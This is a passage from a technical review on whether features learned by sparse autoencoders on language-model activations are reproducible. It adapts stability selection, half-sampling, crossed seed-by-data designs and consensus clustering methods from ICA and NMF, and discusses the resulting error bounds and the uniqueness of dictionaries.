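Stability selection has the same difficulty with correlated features. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026), which presents software for stability selection on scientific data, points out that swapping one variable for a near-equivalent barely worsens the fit, and that an excluded variable may still be informative. If two SAE features for praise fire on nearly the same reviews, the lasso could select one in some subsamples and the other in others, so that both miss the threshold. The researcher can avoid this by counting them as one cluster, as Faletto and Bien do.

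Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) used a similar merging step to analyse DNA sequences in *SeqMaestro*. They fitted many kinds of simple model to predict where a gene-silencing mark first returns after a drug has removed it. Most of the models relied on how often the letter C precedes a G, but they expressed it as a raw count, a ratio or a number of distinct short sequences. The software merged these into one concept. It then checked whether the concept recurred over random half-samples, whether it predicted the outcome on its own, and whether removing it made a model less accurate. An SAE researcher could use all three checks, but would have to remove near-duplicate features together, since removing only one barely reduces accuracy.

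Some programs compute selection frequencies without providing the error bound. Barnard's software counts a variable as selected if its importance is above the median, so every fit selects about half of the variables. Barnard chose this rule because it works with nine different learning algorithms. With 16,384 features and the software's default threshold of 0.7, the bound would be 10,240 false selections. The frequencies can still rank features, but they do not limit the number of false selections.

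Barnard's advice on measuring accuracy applies to any of these methods. The researcher should set some texts aside before selecting features, because the final model looks more accurate than it is when tested on texts that influenced the selection. Enkhbayar reports 77.4% accuracy, but only on the training data.

### The code of a single activation

With a frozen dictionary, coding one activation is a sparse regression with 768 rows and 16,384 columns, about 64 of which should become active. A researcher could fit the lasso to 384 randomly chosen coordinates, repeat this a hundred times and keep the features that recur, but the selection frequencies would not have their usual meaning.

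In the riboflavin data, each row is a separate bacterial sample, and the researcher could in principle collect more. The 768 coordinates of an activation are parts of one vector, so there are no more to collect. Their values also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the activation and the dictionary together changes the coordinates but leaves the full lasso problem unchanged, because rotation preserves lengths. The half-samples do change, so the selection frequencies would partly depend on the axes used to store the vector.

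The reconstruction residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce, causes a further problem because regression theory treats the unexplained part of the outcome as random error, independent from row to row. GPT-2 computes the same activation for the same text every time, apart from rounding, so there is no measurement error to average away. In the main setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, the SAE leaves about 11% of the variance unexplained, and some of that probably comes from concepts that the dictionary lacks.

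When a feature has not fired for more than 20 batches, an auxiliary loss trains it to reconstruct the residual. This is useful only if the residual contains directions worth learning, so the training recipe is indirect evidence that the autoencoder is missing some concepts. If a missing concept points partly along an irrelevant feature, that feature will seem useful in both halves of the coordinates.

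This makes the bound much weaker. The proof assumes that the two halves are independent, so an irrelevant feature with a 1 in 256 chance of selection on one half (64 out of 16,384) has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of selection on both. If the same features were always selected on both halves, the chance would stay at 1 in 256, and the limit would rise from 0.31 false selections to 80, which is more than the number of features in the code.

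Halving the coordinates also makes the features harder to tell apart. Among 16,384 random directions, the cosine similarity between a given direction and its closest neighbor averages about 0.14 in 768 dimensions and about 0.20 in 384. Even the full set of coordinates may not determine the code. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries always allow a second encoder that reconstructs the data within the same error tolerance but activates different features on some inputs. For such a dictionary, a selection frequency would reflect which of the equally good codes the solver tends to return.

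Bagging could defeat the purpose of a sparse code, even though it helped most when rows were scarce relative to variables. If each of 30 fits has 64 active features, their average could have up to 1,920. Both methods are also slow. A standard lasso solver adds one feature at a time, and for each it compares every column with the residual, which takes about as much work as one encoder pass. A hundred fits of 64 steps, each on half the coordinates, take about as much work as 3,200 encoder passes for a single token.

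### Retraining on half-samples

Neither of these analyses tests whether the dictionary would come back, because both keep it frozen. Testing that requires new SAEs. No published study appears to have trained SAEs on half-samples, computed selection frequencies and derived an error bound from them. A procedure that stays close to stability selection would look like this:

1. Fix a collection of texts and split it at random into two halves, keeping every text whole. Make 50 such splits.
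2. Train one SAE on the activations from each half, with a new seed each time and all other settings unchanged.
3. Scale all decoder directions to length one. Then either match them to the features of a reference SAE or cluster the directions from all 100 runs.
4. For each reference feature or cluster, compute the share of runs that contain a match, for example a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
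5. Keep the directions whose share reaches the threshold.
6. Build a decoder from these directions, freeze it and train a new encoder.

If each run in step 2 uses a new seed, the frequencies reflect variation in both the starting weights and the data. Using the same seed for every run isolates the effect of the data, but some of the agreement between runs may then come from their shared starting weights.

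Columns have to be matched across runs before counting or averaging, because a column's position in the decoder is arbitrary. Column 412 of one run is usually unrelated to column 412 of another, so the two are nearly perpendicular. The average of 100 perpendicular unit vectors has a length of 0.1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each of them, so it represents none of them. If the 100 vectors are matched and have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.9, their average has a similarity of 0.95 with each one and, rescaled to length one, is a reasonable estimate of a shared direction.

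A reference SAE is convenient, but the procedure can then keep only features that the reference contains. A feature that appeared in 95 of the 100 runs would be lost if the reference lacked it. Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this by pooling features from all their runs. They consider the features one at a time and add each to the pool only if its similarity to every feature already there is below 0.7.

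The result can depend on the order in which the directions are considered. Suppose directions A and C each have a similarity of 0.75 with B but only 0.5 with each other. The pool ends up with A and C if A comes first, but with only B if B comes first. Clustering all the directions at once removes the dependence on order, but someone still has to decide whether A, B and C are one feature or two.

The run that a direction comes from always contains a perfect match for it, so that run should not count toward the direction's frequency. Counting it would make little difference with 100 runs, but with four it would guarantee every direction a frequency of at least 25%.

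A strict threshold may also leave the dictionary short of features. Gerasimov and colleagues found only about half of the features stable in their main setting, and they fill the new SAE with the 16,384 most frequent features in the pool instead of applying a fixed cutoff. This is practical, but the last features to enter may have quite low frequencies. They then train the new SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens compared with a billion for each original run.

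The encoder needs retraining because a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations, so a feature's encoder weights depend on the other features it was trained with. The features it is now combined with may overlap with it more or less than those did. Freezing the decoder during retraining keeps the selected directions fixed. Gerasimov and colleagues let the directions change, and some features became less reproducible as a result.

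### Older methods that cluster repeated fits

Other fields have used much of this procedure for two decades on methods that also learn their components from the data. Himberg and Hyvärinen proposed it in *ICASSO* in 2003 for independent component analysis (ICA), which separates recordings from many sensors into statistically independent sources. ICA algorithms can end in different local optima, and a finite sample adds further errors. The Icasso software therefore lets the user repeat the analysis with new starting points, bootstrapped data, or both.

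Icasso measures the similarity of two estimated sources by the absolute value of their correlation, ignoring sign because ICA cannot determine it. It then merges similar estimates into clusters step by step. Each cluster's quality is the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to estimates outside the cluster, so a perfectly compact and isolated cluster scores 1. The user can represent a good cluster by its average or by its most central member.

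Himberg and Hyvärinen tested Icasso on two minutes of magnetic recordings from a person's head, running ICA 15 times with 20 sources each time. The most reliable clusters included ones for eye movements, the heartbeat and a digital watch. The fourth most reliable cluster matched nothing they knew of, but it kept its rank whenever they repeated the test. High recurrence can therefore help identify components worth studying, but it does not show what they are.

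Icasso users set the cutoff by judgment. *A simple and objective method for reproducible resting state network (RSN) detection* (2011), a study of ICA on brain scans, describes a way to calculate it. The method groups the observed components at random across runs, measures how reproducible these random groups appear, and accepts a real group only if it appears more reproducible than 95% of them. An SAE would need a stricter cutoff, since 5% of 16,384 features is 819.

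Another ICA method for brain scans, *CanICA* (2009), is closer to half-sampling. It splits the subjects into two groups, learns components from each group and matches them by overlap. It also measures whether the two sets span the same subspace, which they can do even when the individual components differ. This measure is useless for a whole SAE dictionary, because 16,384 directions will normally span all 768 dimensions in every run. It is informative only for a subset of features, such as the unstable ones.

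Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes data as sums of components with no negative entries, resembles an SAE more closely. *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity* (Kotliar, Veres and colleagues, 2019) used NMF to find groups of genes that cells switch on together. In simulations with known groups, repeated runs on the same data often split one group into several components or merged several groups into one. The paper's method, consensus NMF, discards components unlike those of other runs, clusters the rest and takes the median of each cluster. It then holds these medians fixed and recalculates how strongly each cell uses them, much as step 6 retrains the encoder.

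Consensus NMF recovered the true groups more often than single runs did, so combining matched components can improve accuracy as well as agreement. However, when Kotliar and colleagues made some cell types realistically rare, the method missed some of those cell types' gene groups. A consensus method may well miss rare SAE features too, since a feature absent from most runs cannot pass a recurrence threshold even if it is real.

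Stability can also guide the choice of dictionary size. Wu, Joseph and colleagues (2016) introduced this approach for images of fruit-fly embryos in *Stability-driven nonnegative matrix factorization to interpret spatial gene expression*. Cahill, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied it to the mouse brain in *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions*. Cahill's group ran nonnegative matrix factorization 100 times for each number of components from 8 to 30, and scored the disagreement between runs by matching components one to one. On a scale from 0 to 1, disagreement was lowest with 11 components, at 0.02, and was 0.14 with 30.

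The larger model was less stable but reconstructed the data better, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.62. One of the 11 stable components also seemed to represent noise spread across the whole brain. Choosing an SAE's width or sparsity in this way would involve the same trade-off between stability and reconstruction, and might produce a very reproducible dictionary that is too small to be useful.

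These precedents are tiny compared with SAEs. *Single-cell lineage tracing in tumor organoids identifies expansion states*, a recent study of lung cancer, ran consensus NMF 100 times at each size from 4 to 12 components and chose 5. Icasso's test compared about 45,000 pairs drawn from 300 estimated sources. A hundred SAEs with 16,384 features each have 1.6 million directions and 1.3 trillion pairs. Matching every run to a single reference takes 27 billion comparisons, a fiftieth as many. This is a good practical reason to prefer it to full clustering.

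### What the retraining costs

SAE training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so 100 half-size runs take about as long as 50 full ones, compared with 25 for the lasso. At a billion tokens per full run, the GPT-2 experiment would need 50 billion tokens of SAE training. Gerasimov and colleagues used about 96 billion for their 96 runs, so the experiment is feasible on a small model. For the largest SAEs, even a handful of extra runs could require too much compute.

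A single pass of the texts through GPT-2 can supply all 50 pairs of SAEs at once, because each split assigns every text to exactly one SAE in its pair. This requires holding all 100 SAEs in memory, about 2.5 billion weights in total.

Half-size runs also train each SAE on half as many tokens. Shorter training lowers agreement between runs, so the frequencies would probably understate how reproducible a full-size SAE is. Going through each half twice would restore the training length but double the compute to that of 100 full runs. With that much compute, a researcher with enough text could train every run on its own billion tokens. Statisticians use half-samples because they usually cannot collect a hundred new data sets, but SAE researchers can often just use more text.

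Fewer runs would also be enough for a rough answer. For a feature that truly recurs 90% of the time, the standard error of the measured frequency would be about 3 percentage points after 100 runs and 7 after 20. Those 20 half-size runs would use only as much compute as 10 full ones.

It may be possible to predict from one run which features will recur. Lim and colleagues combined six statistics from a single SAE to predict which features would be stable across seeds. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a prediction based only on how often each feature fires. Such predictions could help researchers choose which features to put through a compute-intensive check, but features predicted to be stable across seeds may not be stable when the training data change too.

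## Is the instability caused by the sample of data or by the starting point?

Subsampling changes only the data. If two SAEs differ mainly because they started from different random weights, refitting on half-samples from one starting point would miss most of the instability. The evidence suggests that the starting weights, the order of the data and the choice of data can each change a large part of a dictionary. No published experiment appears to have varied all three together in a way that measures how much each contributes to the instability.

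### Identical data, different starting weights

Gerasimov and colleagues trained groups of SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens, with the same number of SAEs at each training length. Within each group, the SAEs differed only in their starting weights. Longer training reduced the disagreement between them but did not remove it. The share of unstable features fell quickly at first and then levelled off, from about 10% at a billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion.

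Longer runs use more data and take more training steps, so the curve cannot show which caused the early improvement. The plateau is more informative because about 1,300 of the 16,384 features still depend on the starting weights, even though all runs of a given length use the same sample and 10 billion tokens should leave little sampling error.

Some features may be unstable because they have no preferred direction. In a simulation with 32 dimensions, Gerasimov and colleagues gave 80 true features general directions and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and new data would not determine which set to use. The simulation shows that this mechanism can cause instability, but not that it accounts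 for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the many local optima of the non-convex loss. If they are right, the starting weights may be only one source of instability, because any disturbance during training could also send a run to a different optimum.

Li (2026) ran a small test of this idea in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. Li trained SAEs on Pythia-70M in eight runs. Six had different starting weights, and the other two shared their starting weights but received the training data in different orders. After 200 million activations, the overlap between runs with different starts, at a strict cosine threshold of 0.9, had risen to 0.198. The pair with a shared start began with identical dictionaries, and its overlap had fallen from 1 to 0.300. Changing the data order alone therefore removed most of the pair's initial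 agreement.

The pair with the shared start still overlapped somewhat more than the other runs. The gap between the two overlaps was shrinking and might close with more training. But 0.300 comes from a single pair, and both overlaps would be higher at a threshold of 0.7.

### Training on a fraction of the stream

Ghosh and colleagues varied the data instead, comparing SAEs trained on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of a 500-million-token stream with one trained on all of it. They counted shared features using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule for encoder and decoder. BatchTopK in the table is a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features can differ between tokens.

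| Model and type of SAE | Shared at 5M tokens | Shared at 25M | Shared at 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Reconstruction needed far less data, and looking at it alone would suggest that 1% of the data was nearly enough. One measure is how much of the language model's ability to predict the next token remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 features, 80 of them active, this was 97.9% with 5 million tokens and 98.7% with 500 million.

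Many of the unshared features still have partial matches. For Qwen3-8B with BatchTopK at 50 million tokens, lowering the similarity threshold to 0.5 raises the shared portion from 18% to 49%, and lowering it to 0.3 raises it to 73%. A similarity of 0.3 is far above chance in a space of this size, but two features with that similarity could easily respond to different things.

Because of two details of the experiment, we can't safely read the table as a measurement of how strongly features depend on the sample of data.

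Ghosh and colleagues state that training took the same number of steps at every budget and used each selected activation only once. Both statements cannot be true if a run really had only 5 million activations. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 batches, while 500 million fill about 244,000.

In the ReLU SAEs, the sparsity penalty grows to full strength over the first 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would end with about half the intended penalty. Among the full-data SAEs with 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B, halving the penalty from 0.06 to 0.03 raises the number of active features from 84 to 271. But the 5-million-token SAE with a penalty of 0.06 had 83 active features, so it seems to have trained under the full penalty. Either the small runs reused their activations to train for more steps, or they had a shorter warm-up than the one described.

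If the small runs were short, the 2.2% mostly reflects stopping the SAE's training too early. Liu showed, with repeated passes over the same modular-arithmetic data, that training time alone can matter a great deal.

The small and large runs almost certainly also began from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues do not state whether the runs shared a seed, but they list three example pairs of matched features, and in two of them both features have the same index (2782 and 1507). If the starting weights had been independent, the chance of two shared indices among three pairs would be about one in 90 million, even for the narrower of their two dictionary widths.

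A shared starting point probably inflates some of the results. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK features, which Ghosh and colleagues interpret as a sign that recognisable counterparts emerge early. But pair 2782 has an average similarity below 0.2. One of its features responds to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, and the other to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. A faint trace of their shared starting direction could be enough to pair them in both matchings. Shared starting points could also help explain the high ReLU figures. A ReLU feature that never fires gets almost no training signal and stays near its starting direction, so it would count as perfectly reproducible.

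The low BatchTopK figures show that, even with a shared start, changing the training budget can move most features far from where they would otherwise end up. It is unclear how much of this is due to the data. The comparison also lacks a ceiling, because without a second full-data run we don't know how many features two 500-million-token SAEs would share.

### Agreement in the limit

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about what should happen with unlimited data. Let $\hat D_1$ be the dictionary trained on all $N$ activations and $\hat D_q$ the one trained on a random fraction $q$ of them. The distance between the two, after the best reordering $P$ of the columns, is

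$$d = \min_P \|\hat D_q - \hat D_1 P\|_F,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For any fixed $q$ above zero, this distance tends to zero in probability as $N$ grows, and the same holds for the encoders. The theorem needs four conditions:

1. **Common objective.** Both runs have the same architecture, preprocessing and loss, and give every kind of activation the same weight.
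2. **Statistical consistency.** As the data grow, the average loss on each sample approaches the loss on unlimited data, uniformly over all possible SAEs.
3. **Optimisation consistency.** Training comes ever closer to the best loss achievable on its sample.
4. **Identifiability.** All SAEs with the best possible loss on unlimited data have the same features, apart from their order, and SAEs with clearly different features have a clearly worse loss.

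The proof is short. Let $R$ be the loss on unlimited data and $R^*$ its minimum. Let $a_N$ be the largest gap between the sample loss and $R$, and $\eta_N$ the amount by which training misses the best sample loss. The trained SAE $\hat\theta$ then satisfies

$$R(\hat\theta) \le R^* + 2a_N + \eta_N.$$

$a_N$ goes to zero by statistical consistency and $\eta_N$ by optimisation consistency, so the loss of both runs approaches the minimum. By identifiability, both runs then converge to the same features.

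This argument doesn't require the two runs to have the same starting weights, so under these conditions two full-data runs with different seeds would also agree in the limit. The plateau that Gerasimov and colleagues found is therefore evidence that real SAEs don't meet all the conditions, although no finite experiment can refute a claim about a limit. Since $a_N$ should be small after 10 billion tokens, the more likely causes are problems with optimisation or identifiability, and more data doesn't directly help with either. Nelson and colleagues define identifiability in similar terms, as a guarantee that independent trainings on infinite data agree.

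The theorem covers only subsamples drawn without regard to the activations' values. Ghosh and colleagues also tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen and so favours unusual ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the selected vectors were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream at the 5-million budget and 19% longer at 50 million, whereas random samples matched the stream's average length almost exactly.

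SAEs trained on the diverse samples reconstructed activations less well, but their features had better automatic descriptions in 79% of comparisons. Sparsity may explain part of the improvement, because sparser SAEs in this study generally had better descriptions. At 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE designed to have 80 active features averaged only 51 after diverse sampling. The half-samples in stability selection have to be random, because selection frequencies from diverse samples would describe a distribution of activations that the language model does not produce.

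### Agreement inherited from a common start

Archetypal SAEs show how misleading a shared starting point can be. The method first uses k-means clustering to divide the activations into groups and find the centre of each. Every dictionary direction must then be a weighted average of these centres, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so it lies within their convex hull. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance outside the hull. Fel and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, attributed the close agreement between runs to the constraint.

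But every run also started from those centres. *Ablating Archetypes* separated the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point by training ordinary TopK SAEs from the same centres, which is mathematically the same as removing the constraint from an archetypal SAE. The distances below are one minus the average cosine similarity under the best one-to-one matching, so lower values mean closer agreement. $R^2$ is the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs.

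| SAE | Images: distance | Images: $R^2$ | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start produced the agreement, and the constraint reduced it. When archetypal and TopK SAEs began from random dictionaries on Pythia-160M, the constraint also slowed convergence. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK. These experiments covered one class of images and one layer of one language model and did not include a search over settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

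Recurrence is evidence for a feature only if the runs could have turned out differently. For example, two SAEs whose decoders stay frozen at the same random values have identical dictionaries, although neither has learned any direction from the data. K-means centres do depend on the activations, but if every run starts from the same centres, the results may all reflect chance details of that one clustering. Running k-means again on each half-sample, with a new seed, would let those details vary.

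Fixing the seed also changes what the error bound in stability selection means. Suppose a researcher trains on 50 pairs of half-samples, always from seed 0, and matches every run to a reference dictionary fixed in advance. The two halves of each pair are still independent given that seed, so Shah and Samworth's bound still applies, but it now limits the number of selected features that training *from seed 0* rarely finds. A feature found in every run from seed 0 but never from any other seed would have a selection frequency of 100% and would not count as an error.

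### A different corpus

Half-samples of one corpus all come from the same mixture of text, so they cannot show which features depend on that mixture. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that this dependence is large. The post trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 features on layer 8 of GPT-2 and matched each feature to its nearest neighbour in another SAE.

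About 55% of features matched when the seed changed, both on OpenWebText (web pages) and on TinyStories (simple machine-written children's stories). Far fewer matched when the corpus changed and the seed apparently stayed the same, with an overlap of 29% between the Pile and RedPajama, two broad text collections, and 6% between TinyStories and RedPajama. Reconstruction carried over reasonably well between corpora, much as it held up under the small budgets used by Ghosh and colleagues.

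The post compares only two seeds, and its SAEs were still changing. The author reports in a comment that only about 70% of features matched between 100 million and 400 million tokens of training. The ranking is still hard to dismiss for TinyStories, whose vocabulary contains little that would lead an SAE to learn features for law or programming. It is weaker evidence about two random halves of the Pile, which contain nearly the same mixture. A researcher who wants features that hold across kinds of text should therefore vary the corpus deliberately.

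The data may also affect how much the seed matters. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) compared the overlap between two seeds across training sets, including text that the language model had generated. Gerasimov and colleagues, who summarise this work, report that training on the model's own text improved agreement between seeds. If so, researchers cannot measure the effect of the seed on one corpus and subtract it from results on another.

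### What a crossed design would separate

A crossed design trains an SAE for every combination of several seeds and several subsamples. Five of each would give 25 runs, which on half-samples would take as much compute as 12.5 full runs. Of the 300 pairs of runs, 50 share only a seed, 50 share only a subsample, and 200 share neither. If agreement is no higher among pairs that share only a subsample than among pairs that share neither, the sample of data is not a separate source of instability.

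The grid also helps with individual features. Let $Y$ be 1 if a run contains a match for a given feature and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability of a match when both seed and subsample are random. The variance of $Y$ splits into three parts:

$$p(1-p) = V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{both}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between the averages for different seeds, $V_{\text{data}}$ is the variance between the averages for different subsamples, and $V_{\text{both}}$ is the variance that depends on the particular combination of seed and subsample.

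Three features could each appear in 15 of the 25 runs, or 60%, but in different patterns. Feature A appears with three of the seeds, whatever the subsample. Feature B appears with three of the subsamples, whatever the seed. Feature C is scattered so that every seed and every subsample has three matches. Half-sampling with one seed would give the correct 60% for B and C, but either 0% or 100% for A. Changing only the seed would give either 0% or 100% for B.

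Many features plausibly resemble C, since changing only the order of the data changed so many of them in Li's pair of runs. If so, half-samples would reveal instability only because any disturbance does. To check this, a researcher could repeat some cells of the grid with the same seed and subsample but a new order. Five seeds give only a rough estimate for any one feature, so averages over groups of features, such as common and rare ones, would be more reliable.

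A crossed experiment does not need half-samples if more text is available. Smaller resamples improved the bagged lasso only when rows were scarce, but activations for training an SAE are plentiful. A billion activations supply about 30,000 numbers for each of the roughly 25 million weights in an SAE with 16,384 features on GPT-2.

Fresh data also permit a much stronger guarantee. Suppose a random run finds a feature half the time, and the threshold is 90%. With half-samples of one data set, the assumption-free bound on the probability that the feature passes is $0.5^2/0.8 \approx 0.31$. With 20 runs that each use a new seed and new text, the matches are independent, and the probability of at least 18 matches is about 0.0002. An SAE researcher with enough text and compute can therefore avoid the weak bound that comes from reusing one data set.

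Data can still be scarce for rare features. A feature that fires twice per million tokens has about 2,000 examples in a billion tokens but only about 10 in a sample of 5 million, and losing half of those 10 could easily determine whether the SAE learns it. Some data sets are also small. *Ablating Archetypes* describes an image experiment that made 20 passes over pictures of rabbits, and a researcher with no more pictures would have good reason to resample them.

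## Which regression guarantees fail when the dictionary is learned?

Two kinds of theorem support stability selection in regression. Error bounds limit how many unreliable variables pass the threshold, and consistency theorems give conditions under which the method finds exactly the right variables given enough data. Both assume the columns of the data table are fixed, whereas an SAE learns its columns. The consistency theorems do not carry over to SAEs, but one of the error bounds does.

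| Regression assumes | A retrained SAE has | Does an error bound survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of named variables | Directions that someone must match between runs | Yes, for a list chosen beforehand |
| A true set of relevant variables | No set that anyone can check | Yes, but it no longer counts false features |
| Interchangeable irrelevant variables | Features that recur at very different rates | Only the complementary-pairs version |
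| A convex problem with one optimum | Many optima, some of them equally good | Yes, if every run draws its own seed |
| A well-conditioned design | A learned and often crowded dictionary | Yes, because the bound never needed this |

### Variables without names

Matching every run to a reference SAE gives a fixed list of directions to count. The proof of the bound then works as before, but only if the list does not depend on the runs' data.

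If a corpus happens to contain unusually many pancake recipes, a reference SAE trained on the whole corpus may learn a pancake feature, and each half of the corpus has enough recipes to produce it again. The feature then recurs in nearly every half-sample, though it would rarely appear in SAEs trained on new text. A list of features from another source would probably not include a pancake feature, so the excess of recipes would do no harm. Building the list by clustering the directions from all the runs causes the same problem. Training the reference SAE on separate texts fixes it and takes one extra run.

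### Nothing to call noise

The original bound limits the number of irrelevant variables selected, so it requires a definition of "irrelevant". In regression, a variable is irrelevant if its true coefficient is zero. If activations are sparse sums of true directions, as *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) assumes, a feature would be irrelevant if it is not close to any of those directions. But we don't know the true directions of a real language model, so we can't count the irrelevant features.

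The original bound also requires the irrelevant variables to be interchangeable. Meinshausen and Bühlmann give the example of normally distributed variables that are all equally correlated. SAE features are far from interchangeable. In the main GPT-2 experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, about half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable.

Even if the features were interchangeable, the bound would be useless, because it relies on each fit selecting only a small share of the variables. In the riboflavin example, the lasso could select at most 57 of 4,088 genes. An SAE run contains matches for about 75% of a reference dictionary, or 12,288 of 16,384 features. With a threshold of 0.9, the bound on false selections is then

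$$\frac{12{,}288^2}{0.8 \times 16{,}384} = 11{,}520.$$

Errors also have different causes in the two settings. With 4,088 genes and 115 samples, some irrelevant genes will correlate with the outcome by chance, and the bound protects against this. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions essentially never reach a similarity of 0.7 by chance. If a misleading feature recurs across SAEs, something the runs share almost certainly produced it.

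The complementary-pairs bound of Shah and Samworth avoids both requirements, because it counts rarely selected variables instead of irrelevant ones.

### A plane with no preferred directions

Neither error bound requires the base method to be convex. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also describe stability selection for greedy methods that add one variable at a time. But when a problem has many equally good solutions, recurrence and averaging can both be misleading.

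Suppose activations fill a plane evenly in every direction, and an SAE codes them with four directions at right angles. It needs four because feature strengths cannot be negative. Every activation lies between two neighbouring directions, and the SAE reconstructs it exactly from those two. If all four directions rotate together, the error is still zero, two features are still active, and the average penalty is the same. Each run therefore ends at an arbitrary angle, which depends on its starting weights and the order of its data. More data would not help, because every angle has exactly the same expected loss. Real activations are never perfectly even, but if they are only slightly uneven, the difference in loss between angles may be too small to matter during training.

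Each direction in one run is at most 45° from its nearest neighbour in another, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.707. At a threshold of 0.7, every feature therefore matches in every run and has a selection frequency of 100%, even though its angle is arbitrary.

At a threshold of 0.9, two directions match if they are within 25.8° of each other. The angle between nearest neighbours is uniformly distributed between 0° and 45°, so a feature matches with probability 25.8/45, or about 0.57. With many runs, requiring a feature to match in 90% of them would almost certainly discard all four features, even though every run found the same plane. The average similarity under the best matching is 0.90, which would look excellent in a comparison of two dictionaries.

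Averaging does not help either. The unmatched directions are spread evenly around the plane, so their average is zero. If the researcher matches each run to a reference, the matched directions are spread evenly up to 45° on either side of it. Their average has a length of 0.90 and points exactly along the reference, so it only reproduces the reference's arbitrary angle. Averaging improves a lasso because all the fits estimate the same coefficients, but here there is no single correct angle.

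The 0.7 threshold completely hides this ambiguity only in two dimensions. In three dimensions, with six directions along three perpendicular axes, rotated randomly in each run, a feature matches about 90% of the time at 0.7 and 30% at 0.9.

### Do unstable features share a subspace?

In the simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues, 20 of the 100 true features were confined to one plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. The pattern was the same with different numbers of active features and with a larger subspace in place of the plane.

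The directions learned for the confined features spanned similar subspaces in different runs, with overlap clearly above chance. But rotation within the plane cannot fully explain the reappearance probability of 0.25. Four well-spaced directions are enough to match every direction in a plane at a threshold of 0.7, so rotation alone would produce a probability near 1. Some of the learned directions probably mix features in the plane with features outside it, or some runs may use very few directions for the plane.

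In this artificial setting, Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the confined features. They took activations on which exactly one unstable SAE feature fired, and added the reconstruction error back to that feature's contribution. If the SAE represents the other features correctly, the resulting vector is close to one of the 20 true features. They then sorted these vectors into 20 clusters and used the cluster centres as new directions, which brought the dictionary noticeably closer to the true features. The method requires knowing that there are 20 such features. Retraining the encoder around the corrected directions did not improve reconstruction, which suggests that finding them would have done little to lower the training loss.

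In GPT-2, unstable features filled fewer dimensions than equally large sets of stable features. Their effective rank, which measures roughly how many dimensions a set of directions fills evenly, was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main dimensions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run worked almost as well on another run.

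This is good evidence that unstable features concentrate in a reproducible part of activation space. But that part has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, which is most of the space, so two features in it can still be perpendicular.

A shared subspace may not explain why some features are unstable. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) analysed a model that predicts protein structures and found four features that respond to zinc-binding sites and one that responds to a particular histidine in a motif found in kinases. Database annotations supported all five interpretations, but the features' average similarity to their matches in two other seeds was only 0.21 to 0.41.

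Jedryszek and Crook checked for a shared subspace by grouping each feature with up to seven others that fire at the same places and comparing the spans of these groups across seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.13 for the five features and 0.36 for features that detect single amino acids. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.02, so there was some agreement, but features that had failed an interpretability test overlapped at least as much. The sample is small, and a different grouping might give a different result. Still, these results don't justify assuming that an unstable feature is a rotated version of something that other runs found.

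### When is the best dictionary unique?

Classical theory gives conditions that rule out ties like the one in the plane. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, assume that each data vector is a sum of at most $k$ columns of an unknown dictionary, plus limited noise. They require that two different sparse codes never produce the same data, which is true of almost every dictionary if the data have at least $2k$ dimensions. They also require the features to occur in combinations varied enough that those containing any given feature share no other feature.

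Given enough data, any dictionary of the right size that reconstructs the data closely must then contain the true directions, up to order and scale, with an error proportional to the noise. This is stronger than agreement between runs because it applies to every good solution, regardless of method.

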